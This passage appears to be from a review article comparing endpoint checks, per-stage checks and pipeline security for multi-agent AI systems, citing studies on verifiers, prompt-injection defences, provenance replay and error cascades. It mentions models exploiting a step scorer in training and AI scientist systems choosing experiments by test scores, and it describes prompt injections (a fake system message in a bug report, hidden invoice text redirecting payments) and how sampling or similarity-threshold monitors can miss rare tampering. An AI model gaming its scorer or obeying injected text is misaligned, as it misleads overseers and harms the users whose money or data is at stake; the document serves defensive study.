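If ten stages each fail 1% of the time after checking, their failure rates add up to 10%, so at least 90% of runs come out right. If the failures always happened in the same runs, 99% would come out right. Without checks, the range was 50% to 95%, so checking every stage also makes the pipeline's reliability much easier to predict.

The bound is less useful for long pipelines. If each of a hundred stages fails 1% of the time, the failure rates add up to 100%, so the bound doesn't rule out every run failing. Calculating the bound also requires each stage's failure rate inside the pipeline, which isolated tests may understate.

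Mittal reports no measurements of real systems and does not claim that stage checks can guarantee a correct result. Mittal cites the end-to-end argument and leaves the final judgement to the application and its human owners, because only they have the information needed to tell whether an answer is correct.

### What stage checks look at

The simplest stage checks are rules about form and range. A program can confirm that a date is real, that an account number has valid check digits and that an amount is within the supplier's usual range. If the supplier normally charges about €2,000, a range rule would flag €1,840 misread as €7,840, but not as €1,340. A rule that the invoice lines must add up to the total would probably catch both errors.

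Other checks compare a result with its source. The extracted amount should appear on the invoice, and the account number should match the trusted record. *AgentCheck* (2026), a tool for testing agents, includes several faults that pass simple format checks, such as out-of-date data, contradictory sources and an answer about the wrong topic. It also includes empty replies, which an agent should treat as missing information. If a search for earlier payments returns nothing because the database is down and the agent concludes that the invoice is unpaid, no format check will catch the error.

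When there is no rule or source to check the work against, a model can score it. Researchers have practiced this most on math problems. In a typical experiment, one model writes many solutions to a problem and a second model picks the best. The second model can learn from outcomes (whether final answers were right) or from labels on individual steps.

*Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato et al., DeepMind, 2022) found that training on outcomes and training on steps produced about the same rate of wrong final answers. Sound reasoning still required step feedback or a scoring model that imitated it. Among solutions with a right final answer, the share with faulty reasoning fell from 14.0% in the previous best system to 3.4%. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., OpenAI, 2023) used harder problems and about 800,000 human labels on steps. Selecting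 solutions by step scores solved 78.2% of the test problems, compared with 72.4% for outcome scores.

Later work made step scoring look less essential. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proved that if the training data cover the possible solutions well enough, learning from outcomes is statistically harder than learning from steps by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model describes step scoring as useful for ranking finished answers but not worthwhile in training. Steps were hard to define and to label automatically, and the model learned to exploit the scorer. Both results mainly concern how to train a model, so they are weak evidence about whether a company should check a stage's output before using it.

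*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct success for stage checks. Wang and colleagues cite it as an example of local error detection. The task was the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system sampled several answers for each move, discarded malformed ones and took a vote among the rest. To have an even chance of finishing without error, it could make no more than about one error per 1.5 million moves on average. The puzzle suits this method unusually well because every step is tiny and has one right answer, and the strategy is known in advance. Few stages of an office pipeline have these features.

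### The VReAct pilot

*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) applies stage checks to a common type of agent called ReAct. A ReAct agent alternates between reasoning, acting and reading the result until it decides it has finished, and nothing outside this loop can reject its work. *VReAct* adds verifiers at three levels. One compares each tool result with the step that requested it, another checks whether the intermediate results fit together, and a third compares the final answer with the original request. This structure is borrowed from the V-model in software engineering, which pairs each level of a design with a test of the same scope.

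A separate program enforces the verdicts, so the agent cannot ignore a rejection. After a fixed number of rejections at one level, the agent stops and reports which level failed. At each level, ordinary rules that Afoud and Wu call gates run first, without any model calls. A model judge then checks only what passes the gates.

The pilot left out the middle level. Every version of the agent used the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The agents answered five questions from MuSiQue, a collection whose questions each require several linked facts, and most versions attempted each question twice.

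| Version | Runs | Correct | No answer | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain agent** | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| **Agent with a planner** | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| **Gates, no planner** | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| **Gates and a planner** | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| **Gates, a planner and judges** | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Gates accounted for eight of the nine corrections, meaning rejections after which the agent gave a different answer that passed. This looks like a large effect, but the versions with gates also had other controls, including a rule that refused to repeat an identical action. The plain agents failed by calling the same tool until they hit a limit, so that rule alone might explain most of the difference. Afoud and Wu say so themselves and draw no statistical conclusions. They also report that the second attempts of the versions with gates repeated the first exactly, in which case eight out of ten is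 really four out of five. (The single correct answer in the version with gates and a planner is hard to square with exact repetition.)

No run in the pilot produced a confident wrong answer, so the pilot did not test the central claim that stage checks stop plausible errors before they spread. The checked agents did stop and state why, which is useful in a pipeline because the next stage can distinguish a missing answer from a real one. Informal trials with larger models did produce fluent wrong answers. The judge rejected some of them, but the gates rejected none.

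### Splitting a task until each part can be checked

Many tasks have no obvious stage check. A company cannot write a simple test for "prepare this supplier's payment", but it can write one for some of the parts. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, describes "contract-first decomposition", under which an agent may delegate a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, expensive or complex to verify, the agent keeps splitting the task until the available tools, such as unit tests or formal proofs, can verify the parts.

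For the invoice, one part might be to extract amounts that add up to the stated total, and another to return an account number that matches the trusted record. Each handover is then an endpoint for whoever delegated the work, so the proposal applies the endpoint view at every stage.

Tomašev and colleagues also explain how this would work along a chain of agents. Suppose agent A delegates a task to B, and B delegates part of it to C. A has no contract with C and cannot verify C's work directly, so B must verify it. B then delivers the finished task with signed records of the checks along the chain. A verifies B's own work and uses the records to confirm that B checked C's. Accountability follows the same contracts, so if an error by C costs A money, A holds B liable and B seeks compensation from C. In longer chains, the same arrangement applies at every link.

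A's confidence in C's work therefore depends on how well B checks it. A signature shows that B vouched for the work, but B may have used a poor test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify B's monitoring process, which moves some of the trust to the certifier. They also accept that very simple, low-risk tasks may not justify the overhead of contracts and verification. The paper reports no experiment, so it is unclear how many real tasks agents could split this way, or how much overhead the splitting would add.

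### False alarms add up

Every additional check is another chance to reject good work. If each of ten stage checks wrongly rejects 5% of correct results, about 40% of fully correct runs will fail at least one check. A single check on the final output with the same error rate would wrongly reject 5% of them.

How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after an alarm. If the pipeline automatically repeats the stage, they add only about 5% to the number of stage runs. If every alarm goes to a person, someone has to look at two in five correct invoices. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests will start approving them by habit. The researchers propose letting routine steps through and asking for human attention only when a step is critical or uncertain. This arrangement still allows automatic rules at every stage, but not human review at every stage.

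Redoing the work doesn't help when the check is at fault. In the VReAct pilot, a judge rejected all five plans because they did not guarantee that two things would turn out to be the same. No plan can guarantee what a search will return, so no new plan could have passed, and the system had to continue without an approved one. The gates that use less compute are less likely to set impossible conditions, since a programmer can inspect exactly what they require.

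### Every part can pass while the whole is wrong

One question in the VReAct pilot asked for the son of the Italian navigator who explored the east coast of Ignacio Esparza's birth continent for England. The correct answer is Sebastian Cabot. The agent planned four steps, and the first correctly found that Esparza was born in Guadalajara, Mexico. The second looked for a navigator connected with the region and returned the wrong man, Giovanni Battista Caviglia. The third was supposed to find who had explored the east coast of "the region" from step two, but step two had returned a person. The third step returned James Cook, and the fourth never finished.

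Every stage check passed because each result was non-empty, had the expected type and appeared in a paragraph the agent had retrieved. The checks at MIT had the same weakness, since gateways corrupted files even though every link between them passed its own check.

Afoud and Wu reply that the missing middle level would have caught the fault. A simple rule could have detected that step three needed a region but received a person. They expect similar failures in programming, where an edit can pass its own test and break three others, so they plan to run all the tests after the edits are combined. The reply is reasonable, though they have not yet built this level. It also implies that checking individual stages is not enough. Some checks have to cover several stages together, and a check that covers all of them is a check on the final result.

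### Agents miss plausible faults

The easiest way to check every stage is to ask each agent to watch for problems in what it receives. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), which Wang and colleagues cite, tested six models on 24 tasks with simulated services such as travel booking and share trading. Agents flagged explicit tool errors in 91% of trials but plausible wrong values in only 59%.

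Kraishan inserted one fault into each affected run. In three conditions, the agent received an explicit error because a tool timed out, disappeared or rejected a renamed parameter. In the fourth, the call succeeded but returned a wrong value, such as a number 20% to 60% too high or too low, or a list missing an item. Another model judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, and it agreed with a human on 86% of the 92 trials that both assessed.

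The 59% figure probably overstates how well agents notice wrong values. In runs with no inserted fault, agents still reported a problem 27% of the time. Some of these reports were correct, because the simulated services produce errors of their own, such as failed logins. A wrong value raised the reporting rate by 32 percentage points, while an explicit error raised it by 64. Instructing agents to check each result made no measurable difference. Models with extended reasoning noticed fewer faults than their counterparts without it, by about nine points.

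Some of the missed faults may have been impossible to detect at the time. *SSCBench* (2026), an examination of fault-injection tests like this one, notes that later tool calls may reveal a fault in time, too late or never. If a service returns a believable but wrong share price and the agent has no second source, the agent cannot detect the error. The judge in Kraishan's study also saw only what the agent said next, so it would have missed an agent that realized the mistake several steps later. All six models were about a year old or older when the study appeared, and newer ones may do better.

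Not every missed fault did lasting damage. Two runs of the same task without inserted faults ended in the same state only 63% of the time, and the match rate for runs with a wrong value was not clearly lower. The comparison covers only the state of the simulated services, so it would miss a wrong figure in the agent's final message to the user.

A supporter of stage checks can answer that Kraishan tested agents watching their own inputs, whereas a proper stage check is separate from the agent and has its own source of information. A program that compares the extracted amount with the invoice makes the same comparison however plausible the amount looks. Such a check can catch the misread invoice and, if the company has a trusted supplier record, the changed account number. When only one source can supply a value, a separate stage check has no more to compare it with than the agent did.

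## The case for securing the pipeline itself

Endpoint checks and stage checks both look for signs of a fault, and someone who manipulates a pipeline will try not to leave any. Comparing the pipeline's output with a forged invoice won't reveal the forgery. If an agent emails the supplier file to a stranger, the harm is done before anyone checks the agent's work. People who hold the third view therefore assume that some stage will eventually do what an attacker wants, so they try to limit what that stage can do and to prove where each result came from.

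### Text that can fill in a value but not choose an action

Prompt injection works because a language model reads its instructions and its data as one stream of text. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of a public bug report that ends with a fake system message. A person sees an ordinary report with an odd footer, but nothing in the text marks for the model where the report ends and real instructions begin. Models have become good at resisting obvious tricks, but a single lapse can be enough for an attack to succeed.

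In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison suggested splitting the work between two models. One plans and calls tools but never reads outside text, while the other reads outside text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), uses this split. So does FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). FIDES also attaches labels to every value, recording whether it came from a trusted source and who may read it. The invoice would pass through such a design as follows:

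1. The manager asks for a supplier's latest invoice to be paid. The planning model reads this request, which counts as trusted.
2. A tool fetches the invoice. Since an outsider wrote it, the system labels the text untrusted and stores it under a name. The planning model sees only the name.
3. The planning model asks the second model to extract the amount. The system stores the answer under another name and labels it untrusted too, because it comes from untrusted text.
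4. Another tool looks up the account number in the supplier file, which the company controls. The system labels this number trusted.
5. The planning model proposes a payment with these two values. An ordinary program compares the labels with the company's rules and either makes the payment or blocks it.

Hidden text that asks for the supplier file to be emailed has no effect here, because only the second model reads it and that model cannot send anything. Hidden text with a different account number also has no effect, as long as the company's rule requires a trusted account number. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes that tracking a value's origin allows rules to consider that origin as well as what the value contains.

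The protection depends on the exact rule. Costa and colleagues describe a looser one, under which untrusted text must not influence the choice of tool but may supply the values the tool uses. If the planning model then took the account number from the invoice, the payment the manager requested would go to the thief. Requiring every value to be trusted would block even honest payments, because the amount comes from the invoice. The company needs a separate rule for each value, which FIDES allows.

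The labels for secrecy work similarly. Suppose the manager and the accountant may read the supplier file, and the manager and the supplier may read a certain email. Only the manager may read both, so only the manager may read a document that draws on them. Before an agent sends anything, the system checks that every recipient may read it.

### What the labels guarantee

If the labels and the rules are right, no wording in an untrusted document can get a forbidden tool call past the check. This guarantee is stronger than a low attack success rate in tests, because it also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. But in FIDES, someone who can see which tools an agent calls may still learn something about the secret data behind its choices. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which develops a formal theory of such systems, also argues that neither CaMeL nor FIDES gives a sound guarantee for agents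 that write and run arbitrary code.

Costa and colleagues report that no attack in their tests succeeded with the rules switched on, though they do not count attacks that only altered text.

The separation also makes some ordinary tasks difficult. When the manager asks the agent to read three emails and schedule a meeting if one of them requests it, the next action depends on untrusted text. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) states that a plan in CaMeL cannot depend on what the tools return. FIDES lets the planning model read the text, but then restricts what the agent may do. The planning model can also send the second model a yes-or-no question and receive only the answer. A yes or no is unlikely to carry an instruction, but an attacker may still be able to make the answer wrong.

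### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues measured how securing the pipeline affected task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings. The table shows the share of tasks their GPT-4o agents completed when nobody was attacking.

| | Plain agent, no rules | Plain agent, rules on | FIDES, rules on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Office work** | 75% | 37% | 59% |
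| **Travel** | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| **Banking** | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| **Slack messaging** | 93% | 20% | 48% |

The plain agent reads outside text directly, so once it has opened one untrusted document, the rules bar it from many later actions. FIDES avoids some of this loss by hiding the text, but it still completes only 50% of the tasks on average across the four settings, compared with 84% for the plain agent without rules. Many of the banking failures are intended, because those tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent. FIDES does better with a stronger model, completing 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1. Both models are now old, and current ones may lose less performance under the rules.

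Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, put the loss for such designs at up to 30%, although the table shows larger drops in banking and messaging. They also think the usual comparison is unfair because developers rarely let an unprotected agent act alone. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, asks the user to approve any tool call that does more than read. The plain agent's high score therefore depends on having a person available to approve its actions. Labels can reduce this work because the system needs to ask only about actions that break a rule.

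Kolluri and colleagues' own agent, Prudentia, takes the rules into account when it plans. On AgentDojo, it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES and completed up to 9% more tasks without any approvals. It can also ask the user to endorse a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that the user would approve each one. Their results do not show how often people would endorse a malicious email, and one mistaken endorsement would make the agent trust everything in it.

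*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) enforces the rules through a programming language. The agent writes its plan as a Haskell program, and a type checker examines it before it runs. For the invoice, a developer could make the payment function accept only values of the type "supplier account" and let only the lookup in the supplier file create such values. A program that built an account from the invoice text would fail the check and never run. If the agent hands part of the task to another agent, the same or stricter limits apply to that agent. The paper reports that its agents complete more AgentDojo tasks than agents using CaMeL.

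### Someone has to write the rules

All these systems depend on people to label the sources and write the rules. Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. In that version, a tool without a label counts as trusted. A developer who forgets to label the tool that reads invoices loses the protection against forged ones, probably without noticing. Microsoft has asked users whether such tools should count as untrusted. *APPA* (2026), a later design, lets unlabelled data pass through intermediate steps without blocking it too early, and it lets the model propose any action but not authorize it.

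More detailed rules can block fewer legitimate tasks, but they are also easier to get wrong, and strictly enforcing a wrong rule doesn't help. *SPA* (2026), a system for agents that keep information between requests, points out that with such rules, security depends on each tool's policy being correct and complete.

### A trusted label on a false value

A correctly labeled value can still be false, because the label records only where the value came from. Suppose a supplier is owed €1,840 and someone changes the amount on the invoice to €4,840. The second model extracts the amount correctly, the system labels it untrusted, and the rule lets untrusted amounts through because every amount comes from an invoice. Costa and colleagues give a similar example, in which hidden text in an email causes the second model to return an empty summary. They suggest requiring trusted values where such tampering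 matters. The company would then have to take the amount from its own purchase order, which is possible only if it has one.

Values labeled as trusted can also be false. If an employee believed a forged letter and changed the bank details in the supplier file, the system will label the thief's account number as trusted. Labels also don't prevent the model's own mistakes. Costa and colleagues note that models misread instructions and make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trustworthy.

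### Limits outside the agent

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) proposes enforcing limits outside the agent, in the network. Each agent is paired with a "sidecar", a separate program that all the agent's requests and messages must pass through. The sidecar can allow a request, remove part of it, refuse it or ask a person. Its rules come from a central service that the agents cannot change. By default, an agent cannot contact anyone. For each task, it receives permissions that specify the destination, the type of data and the purpose.

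In the invoice pipeline, the sidecar for the reading stage could block all messages to the outside world. The sidecar for the payment stage could refuse any payment that is above €5,000 or goes to an account not in the supplier file. Taking over the model would not let an attacker get around these limits. The altered invoice for €4,840 would still go through, but the company would know it could lose at most €5,000 on one payment.

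Tran and colleagues think this is consistent with the end-to-end argument. On their reading, the test is whether the endpoint can do the job completely. The endpoint that would have to stop a leak is the agent itself, and a manipulated agent cannot be relied on to restrain itself, so the job belongs outside the agent.

This reading is persuasive for simple limits, such as a list of permitted destinations, and it fits Saltzer and colleagues' own case for encryption inside the network. It is less convincing for rules that depend on meaning. Whether a bank account number belongs in a particular email depends on the task, and the sidecar has information about the task only if something else supplies it. This weakens Tran and colleagues' claim that central control leaves no part of the job to be done elsewhere.

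They would pass such cases to a separate component in the sidecar that considers the user's intent and the agent's recent actions. They admit that an attacker could manipulate the context the agent supplies to this component. This is the difficulty Saltzer and colleagues described, since the knowledge needed for the decision is in the application.

The sidecar controls only what leaves the agent. Filtering what comes in is harder, because a malicious sender can hide or fake the information the filter needs. Tran and colleagues suggest that senders could attach labels the recipient can verify. Their paper describes a reference design without measurements, so it is unclear how often the sidecar would block legitimate work.

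### Who sent it, what ran and whether it is true

The simplest verifiable label is a digital signature, which shows who sent a message and that nobody has changed it since. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that signed documentation from a known author might justify looser rules than anonymous text would. But a signature does not show how the sender produced the message. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), Ziling Zhou points out that a compromised agent with a valid certificate can run any model it likes and sign the output.

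To rule this out, the recipient needs an attestation, a verifiable statement of which model or program produced the output and from what input. Even a perfect attestation does not show that the output is true. If the invoice contains the thief's account number, the right model can read the right file, extract that number correctly, and produce a valid attestation, and the money will still go to the thief.

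Zhou, who works for the company Genupixel, also argues that verifiability is a property of the whole chain. Suppose nobody can verify the stage that looks up the bank details. A verifier can rerun the next stage and confirm that it correctly processed the account number it received, but that number could have come from anywhere. One unverifiable stage therefore leaves all later outputs without a proven origin, however well the other stages can be verified. A missing record has the same effect, because nobody can rerun a stage without knowing its input.

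Zhou concludes that models whose outputs repeat reliably should go in the middle of a pipeline and less repeatable ones at the end. If a less repeatable model has to go in the middle, a person, trusted hardware or a second independent run should check its output there.

The theorem is about where a result came from, and a result of unknown origin can still be correct. A manager who compares the final account number with a trusted record can rely on that comparison even if no stage is verifiable. Proof of origin is more useful to a recipient who has no such record.

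### Replaying a sample of runs

One way to verify a stage is to replay it, which means running the declared model again on the recorded input and comparing the outputs. Replaying every run roughly doubles the cost, so Zhou proposes replaying a random sample. Let ε be the share of runs in which the stage's output deviates from what the declared model would produce. The chance that n independent random replays all match is then

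(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If all n replays do match, the verifier can rule out any ε for which this chance is below some small number a. This leaves

ε ≤ 1 − a^(1/n).

With a = 0.05 and n = 59, the bound is about 5%. If the stage deviated in more than 5% of its runs, 59 replays would all match less than 5% of the time. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 replays, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The calculation assumes that the verifier picks runs to replay at random from the stage's real work and that the attacker cannot predict the selection. It also depends on an honest record of each input. Zhou therefore has both the sender and the receiver sign every handover, so that a compromised stage cannot invent its own input afterwards.

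The bound limits how often a stage deviates, but not the damage it does. Zhou suggests that an attacker who deviates rarely can have only a limited effect, but a thief may need only one payment. If a stage changes the account number on one invoice in 10,000, a sample of 59 runs has a 0.59% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the company would have to replay 9,500 of the 10,000 runs.

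Deciding whether two outputs match is also hard. Zhou tested nine models with their randomness setting at zero and compared repeated outputs character by character. On average, 98.7% of characters matched for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 16.9% for Kimi K2.5. Outputs from different models matched in 11.4% of characters. A verifier who insists on identical outputs would therefore reject much honest work, so Zhou also lets the verifier accept outputs whose similarity is above a chosen threshold.

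The threshold is 98% for agents that write code and 10% for those that write prose. Zhou calls 11.4% well below even the 10% threshold, but it is slightly above it, so that threshold could let many substituted models through. A higher threshold worked better in a later experiment, in which Zhou retrained three small open models to misbehave on certain prompts and replay detected about 99% of the altered versions.

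Even a strict threshold can miss a change to a single value. If someone changes a 22-character account number in a 2,000-character report, at least 98.9% of the characters still match. Replay with a threshold is therefore a reasonable test for a swapped model, but to detect a changed bank account, the verifier would have to compare the account numbers exactly.

### Trusted hardware and proofs of inference

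Trusted hardware removes the need for replay. The model runs in a protected part of a processor, which signs a statement of what code it ran. The recipient has to trust the chip maker and its supply chain. Zhou considers trusted hardware the strongest guarantee practical without a proof, but most companies that sell access to models did not offer it in early 2026.

A cryptographic proof of inference relies on mathematics instead of trust in the hardware. The operator runs the model and produces a proof that the output came from running the declared model on the input. The proof certifies the computation, much as a Lean proof certifies a theorem. The table gives Zhou's assessment of each method, with costs as of March 2026.

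| | What it shows | What the recipient must trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signature** | Who sent the output, and that nobody changed it | The sender's key | About 0.1 milliseconds to check |
| **Replay** | The output resembles what the declared model gives | The record of the input and whoever reruns the model | One more model run per replay |
| **Trusted hardware** | The declared code ran | The chip maker and its supply chain | Special hardware |
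| **Proof of inference** | The declared model produced the output | The cryptography and the software that checks the proof | About 120 seconds to produce and 10 milliseconds to check |

The 120-second figure is for a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Proving ten stages of that size one after another would take about 20 minutes per invoice, but the recipient could check all ten proofs in a tenth of a second. By contrast, signing and recording the handovers in a test pipeline added about 10 milliseconds to runs that took a minute.

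Zhou also describes a proof that an output and its replay are similar enough. The proof takes only 0.2 to 0.75 seconds to produce, depending on the length of the output, and its main benefit is privacy, because it reveals neither text. It does not show that the declared model produced the replay, so the recipient still has to trust whoever ran the replay.

### Trusting trust

The tools in a pipeline can also be compromised. Zhou's system records a fingerprint of each open-source tool's source code, so any change to the code becomes visible. For a closed tool, it can record only the public description, and the supplier can change the program without changing the description. Even when source code is unchanged, this does not prove that the running program has not been compromised.

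Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, gave the classic demonstration of this in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). A compiler translates the readable source code that programmers write into the binary code that a computer runs. Thompson described a compiler that recognizes the login program and adds a secret way in as it translates. Reading the login program's source would not reveal the trick, but reading the compiler's source would.

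Thompson therefore added a second step. The compiler also recognizes its own source code, and when it translates that code, it puts both tricks into the new compiler. The attacker can then delete the tricks from the source, and reading all the source code in the system would not reveal them. Compilers are usually written in the language they translate, so people build each new version with the previous one, which passes the tricks on.

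David A. Wheeler worked out an answer in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005) and in his 2009 doctoral thesis. Suppose a company suspects its compiler A but has the source code that A supposedly came from. It takes a second, independently written compiler, T, and proceeds in three steps:

1. It uses T to compile A's source code. The result should behave like A, although its binary code will be different because T translates differently.
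2. It uses this new compiler to compile A's source code again.
3. It compares the result, bit by bit, with what A produces when it compiles its own source code.

If A is clean and compiling always gives the same output for the same input, the two binaries will be identical. If A adds something not in its source, they will differ, unless T adds exactly the same thing. T only has to translate A's source correctly and be free of the same trick. Wheeler used the method to confirm that a version of the widely used GCC compiler matched its source, and to expose a Lisp compiler that contained an attack like Thompson's.

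A match shows that the binary corresponds to the source code, which makes the source worth reading again, but someone still has to read it. A company could use this method on the compiler that builds its payment program. The method is much harder to apply to a language model, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training. Few developers publish everything needed to repeat the training, and repeating it would rarely produce exactly the same numbers. Even if the numbers matched, the company would still have to inspect the training data, and nobody can tell by reading that data how the model will behave.

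## Can an error still be found in the final output?

People who favour checking only the final output assume that the recipient can detect a wrong result by testing it. Those who favour checking each stage doubt this, because each stage rewrites its input and may leave out the detail that would reveal a mistake.

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, illustrate the problem with a report on Boeing. One agent records the company's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. A second agent calculates from this that costs rose by 8.3%. A third writes that Boeing faced rising costs because of supply chain disruptions, and a fourth, which has no access to the accounts, approves the text. After the first step, anyone with the accounts can find the error by comparing two numbers. To check the 8.3%, a reader must work out which figures it came from and repeat the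 calculation. The supply chain explanation has no number to compare, but the third agent's sentence also includes the $71.2 billion, so a reader who looked that figure up would catch the mistake.

### Errors planted after the first stage

Their experiment uses the same four roles. A Researcher extracts figures from the filings of US companies, an Analyst computes changes and ratios, a Writer turns these into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a Reviewer checks whether the report is consistent with itself. Each agent after the first sees only the text from the agent before it. Singh and Pawar took 140 tasks from FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings with known answers. They altered 346 figures in the Researcher's output, changing amounts by 15 to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

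Two detectors then checked the text after every stage. One was GPT-4o, used as a judge without access to the documents, so it could only look for suspicious claims. The other was a simple program that compared the numbers in the text with the known answers, the supporting passages and the Researcher's original text.

| Text examined | Found by the model judge | Found by the number comparison | Found by at least one |
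|---|---|---|---|
| **Researcher's** | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| **Analyst's** | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| **Writer's** | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| **Reviewer's (final)** | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Both detectors missed 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%) in the final text. The largest loss came at the first handover, where figures were turned into ratios. The Reviewer made almost no difference.

Some of the 82 figures may have been missing from the final report. In a second experiment, 39% of the altered figures were gone by the last stage even though nobody checked anything. This means that 23.7% is not a clean measure of hidden errors. A report can still be wrong after an altered figure disappears, because a ratio calculated from that figure can remain.

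A better judge helps up to a point. Singh and Pawar tried five models on the Researcher's text, where errors are easiest to find, and the models found between 51% and 87% of them. The four models with results for each type of figure all found altered percentages more often than altered dollar amounts, because a percentage that is off by several points often looks absurd and a cost that is off by a sixth may not. GPT-4o is an old model and current ones may do better, but reasoning alone cannot show which of two plausible amounts is in the filing.

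### Finding an error and removing it

The second experiment compared three versions of the pipeline, now running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without a check, 60.7% of the altered figures remained in the final reports. When the numbers were compared only after the last agent, 58.4% remained, and when they were compared at all three handovers, 16.2% remained. Checking at every handover left 96 of the 140 reports with no altered figure, compared with 28 when the check came only after the last agent. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether it is done at all.

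However, their endpoint check could only flag errors, whereas the checks at the handovers sent the next agent a note with the correction. Flagging alone cannot lower the number of errors in a report, so the gap between 60.7% and 58.4% is presumably chance, and the 58.4% is the share of errors that remain when no check corrects them. Singh and Pawar do not report how many errors the endpoint check flagged, but in the first experiment the same kind of comparison found 67.1% of errors in the final text. The three handover checks together flagged 76.9%. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and slightly different tolerances, but it suggests a gap of about 10 points in detection, compared with 42 points in surviving errors.

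The same reasoning applies to the loss of internal consistency from handover checks. A model scored the reports for consistency on a five-point scale, and they averaged 3.93 with handover checks and 4.44 with the endpoint check. But the pipeline with no check averaged 4.16, even though it differed from the endpoint version only by a check that had no effect. The true loss could therefore be about half of what the paper gives. It seems to come mainly from gaps in the text. In 87 of the 266 cases where a check caught an error, the wrong figure disappeared and no later agent replaced it with the right one.

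The comparison program also had the right answers, including a clean copy of the Researcher's text, which no real recipient has. A company that keeps the original filing has a fair substitute and can check the output against it as easily at the end of the pipeline as in the middle. For a recipient without the source, the judge's decline from 72% to 51% is the better guide.

### The denominators of the late checks

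Singh and Pawar also argue that an error is almost impossible to catch once it is part of a narrative. Their third check, between the Writer and the Reviewer, flagged 10.7% of errors, and they treat the other 89.3% as the chance that an error escapes at this point. But only 24.6% of the altered figures, or about 85 of 346, were still in the Writer's text. The published confidence interval for the 10.7% runs from 7.5% to 13.9%, as expected for a sample of 346, while a sample of 85 would give roughly 4% to 17%. So the 10.7% is almost certainly a share of all the planted errors, including those no longer in the text.

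The table recalculates the rates, on the assumption that every flag fell on a figure still in the text.

| Check after the | Altered figures still there | Flagged | Share of all 346 | Share of those still there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Researcher** | 335 | 261 | 75.4% | 78% |
| **Analyst** | 243 | 179 | 51.7% | 74% |
| **Writer** | 85 | 37 | 10.7% | 44% |

The detection rate still falls, but the third check caught more than two in five of the errors that reached it. Those errors were probably harder than average to catch, since two earlier checks had failed to remove them.

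Singh and Pawar multiply their three escape rates to predict that 10.6% of errors survive, which is fairly close to the 16.2% they measured. With the recalculated rates, the prediction drops to about 3%. The formula underestimates survival because it assumes that every flagged error is removed. The first check flagged 261 figures, but 243 altered figures were still in the Analyst's text, so at least 158 of those remained after being flagged. This weakens the paper's advice to concentrate on the first handover. Between the Analyst and the Writer, the pipeline kept 71% of the altered figures without checks and 35% with them, so the second check seems to have been at least as useful as the first.

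Even with the correct answers available, the comparison found more of the errors in the Researcher's text (92%) than in the final report (67%). A wrong figure is easier to catch before another stage transforms it, but with the right reference, most of these errors could still be detected in the final report.

How much evidence is lost also depends on what each stage passes on. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), each agent receives the original question and all earlier answers, not only the latest text. In its three-agent chains, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last, while factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Extra stages therefore need not add errors. Singh and Pawar did not test handovers that keep figures in labelled fields with their sources, which they name as an open question.

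### Faults that leave every number true

A misread figure contradicts its source, but some faults need not contradict anything in the finished work. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined four such faults in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two AI scientist systems that plan experiments, run them and write the paper. The faults were choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, choosing flattering measures of success, and post-hoc selection, in which a system runs many experiments, looks at how each does on the test data, and reports the best one.

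To test for this, Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments to choose from, then reversed the test scores and left the training and validation scores alone. After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 picked the experiment with the best training and validation scores 31.5% of the time, down from 82%, and the one with the worst 49% of the time, up from zero. Agent Laboratory picked the best one 43.5% of the time, down from 78.5%.

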